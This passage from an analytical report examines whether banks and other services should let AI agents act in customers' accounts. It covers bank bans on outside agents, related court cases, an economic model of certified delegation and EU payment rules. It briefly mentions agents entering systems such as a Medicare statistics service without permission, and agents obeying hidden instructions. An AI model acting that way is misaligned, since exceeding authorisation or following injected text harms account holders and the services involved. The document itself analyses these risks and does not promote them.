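Both rules address faults that researchers found in MCP database servers. A shop that connects an agent to stored card numbers through an administrator account could therefore breach a rule that was not written for agents. If the same shop connects the agent to its email, PCI DSS does not apply unless the mailbox contains card data.

For any new agent standard, a buyer should ask who tests compliance and what happens to a supplier that fails. The buyer can't learn either from a supplier's own statement that it "follows" the standard. The standard's wording also matters, because an assessor can check whether a server requires a login or how quickly it revokes a token, but what counts as "appropriate access" is open to dispute for each task.

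The White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September 2026, leaves these points open. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The auditors would at least provide an outside check. But "internal controls" could cover only how a company tests and guards its own models, and not the tools that a customer's agent can call. The standards would have to address tools and tokens directly to affect agent permissions, and the commitments would still be voluntary.

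### JPMorgan turns agents away

A service that holds the account can restrict agents without waiting for a standard. On October 13, 2026, five weeks after Meta launched Muse, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or act in them. A spokesperson quoted in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) said the bank blocks an agent when it detects one using a customer's credentials. JPMorgan still supports sharing data with a customer's permission through open banking providers, which pass account information to other apps.

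Other banks took the same position. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), four of the biggest US banks now block agents that use a customer's login. Outside agents can see account information but can't move money on their own. In effect, the banks have made access read-only for all outside agents, and this took much less time than any of the laws or protocol changes described earlier.

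It is sensible to treat reading account data differently from making payments, because money sent to a criminal may be impossible to recover. Muse users can still connect their accounts through Plaid, a financial technology company, and share balances, transactions and investments. The German bank Scalable Capital has gone somewhat further since August by letting customers place trades through ChatGPT, Claude or Grok. Customers have to approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. This arrangement is evidence that a financial company can let assistants take useful actions without giving them full control of an account.

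The evidence of danger is weaker than Dimon's phrase "rogue agents" suggests. Hong connects the phrase with recent incidents in which agents got into systems without permission, including a public Medicare statistics service. An agent that a customer has sent to check a balance may misread a request or obey a hidden instruction, but it has not broken in. The banks' stronger argument is that they can't see what the customer asked for, so they can't tell a payment the customer wanted from one an attacker arranged.

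Banks also have money at stake. *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a Financial Times figure of about $1.6 trillion in interest-free deposits at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. Much of that money stays where it is because customers rarely look for a better rate, and an agent could look every day. If agents moved a tenth of it into accounts paying 3%, customers would earn $4.8 billion a year, largely at the three banks' expense. A ban on agents moving money prevents these transfers as well as fraud.

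JPMorgan also makes money from the route it prefers. In September 2025 it and Plaid announced an agreement on access to customers' data that included a pricing structure. That doesn't show that the security argument is a pretext, since a bank with no commercial interest could choose the same rule. How JPMorgan treats its own agents will be a better test. The security argument will look much weaker if the bank later lets its own agent move money on a general instruction while refusing a rival that offers equal safeguards. Dimon said the bank was "building tools" to protect customers but didn't describe them.

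Services must also be able to recognise an agent before they can refuse it. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have detected agents inside customers' accounts, but an agent that controls the customer's own browser can look very much like the customer. Meta is working with Sierra, an AI customer service company, on a protocol called Poppy that would let a personal agent identify itself and obtain the customer's permission. Honest developers have little reason to make an agent identify itself to a bank that will then block it, so a protocol like this needs services to offer identified agents some benefit.

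US law gives a service considerable power to refuse access, even when the user consents. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to enter Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the account owners had given permission. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity under the same law because its Comet browser shopped in customers' Amazon accounts. A judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but an appeals court soon paused it.

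### Platform control, user control and certified delegation

If a customer may make a payment by hand, it isn't obvious that the bank should decide whether software can make it for them. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) treats control over an agent's use of a user's account as an economic question, and compares giving that control to the platform, the user, or a certification scheme.

Their model has a user, an agent provider and a platform. Before they bargain, each makes investments that are worth most if they work together. The user sets up workflows, the provider adapts its agent to the platform, and the platform builds security and fraud checks. The parties can't write a contract that covers every future change in the agent or the platform, so they divide the gains after they have invested. The agent's work can also harm others, for instance by exposing private data.

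The model uses the Shapley value to divide the gains, giving each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join. The following example uses invented numbers and is much simpler than the paper's equations, but it shows why control matters.

Suppose an agent is worth $90 a year when all three parties cooperate. Under platform control, the platform can block the agent, so the agent is worth nothing until all three have joined. Whoever joins last adds the full $90. Each party is last in two of the six possible orders, so each receives $30. If the agent costs its provider $32 to build, the provider won't build it, although it would create $90 of value. Economists call this problem hold-up. The provider could ask the platform for a larger share in advance, but the platform's promise is worth little if it can change its terms later.

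Under user control, the platform has to let the agent in. Suppose the user and the provider can then get $60 of value without the platform's help. Averaging over the same six orders gives the user and the provider $40 each and the platform $10, so the provider now builds the agent.

But suppose the agent also causes $20 of expected harm to people outside the bargain, and safeguards costing $5 would prevent it. The provider gains nothing from the safeguards, so it leaves them out. Zhang and Xu find that under user control, the provider spends too little on safety because it bears only part of the harm.

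Under certified delegation, the platform must admit agents that meet a standard and may refuse others. In the example, the provider pays for the safeguards because it earns $40 with a certificate and $30 without one.

| | Platform control | User control | Certified delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's share of the $90 | $30 | $40 | $40 |
| Provider's cost | $32 | $32 | $37, including safeguards |
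| Provider's decision | Doesn't build | Builds without safeguards | Builds with safeguards |
| Harm to others | $0 | $20 | $0 |
| Value left after costs and harm | $0 | $38 | $53 |

The advantage disappears if certification costs too much. If safeguards cost $9, the provider would have to spend $41 to earn $40, so it would never offer an agent worth $49 after all costs. The developers who gave up on Gmail access because of Google's assessment fee faced a similar calculation.

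Zhang and Xu propose a limited right to automate. The user must be able to revoke the agent's authority, and the agent must respect rate limits and do nothing the user couldn't do. The proposal gives no right to copy a site's data wholesale or to defeat its security checks. Zhang and Xu favor user control where most of the value comes from the user's and provider's work, and platform control where a failure would damage security, identity checks or other people's privacy. By that reasoning, a bank has a better case for refusing agents than a shop that wants customers to see its advertisements.

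In the paper's simulations, certified delegation wastes less value than the other two arrangements. Zhang and Xu present the simulations only as illustrations, and they aren't evidence about JPMorgan or any other company. The result depends on the values chosen for inputs such as the harm an agent causes, just as the table above depends on a $20 harm and a $5 remedy. If the harm in the table were $2, user control would leave $56, more than certification would. To learn which arrangement suits banking, someone would have to measure how often customers' agents make wrong payments, what certification prevents and how many providers it drives away.

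Certification also needs a standard that an outsider can verify. A certifier can test whether revocation works, whether the agent keeps a log and how many requests it makes, but will find it harder to test whether each action stays within what the user wanted.

Since 2018, the European Union's second Payment Services Directive has provided a form of certified delegation for ordinary software. It lets companies approved by a national regulator start payments from a customer's bank account with the customer's consent. These companies must carry insurance or a similar guarantee and identify themselves to the bank. The bank can deny them access only for objective, documented reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent use, and must report the refusal to the regulator. If a payment was unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer and can recover the money from the payment company if that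 company was at fault.

The directive also requires a customer's approval of an online payment to be tied to the specific amount and recipient, so software can't use it to send more money or pay somebody else. OAuth scopes leave this problem unsolved. The directive allows exceptions, such as for small payments. An agent working through a licensed company could prepare a $100 payment to Bob, and the customer would approve only that payment.

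That protection requires a moment of the customer's attention for most payments, and people may come to approve them as carelessly as programmers approve commands. It also relies on each payment having an amount and a recipient, which a bank can check without knowing why the customer is paying. A request to tidy a mailbox has no comparable details to check, so a mail service would find it much harder to write an equivalent rule.
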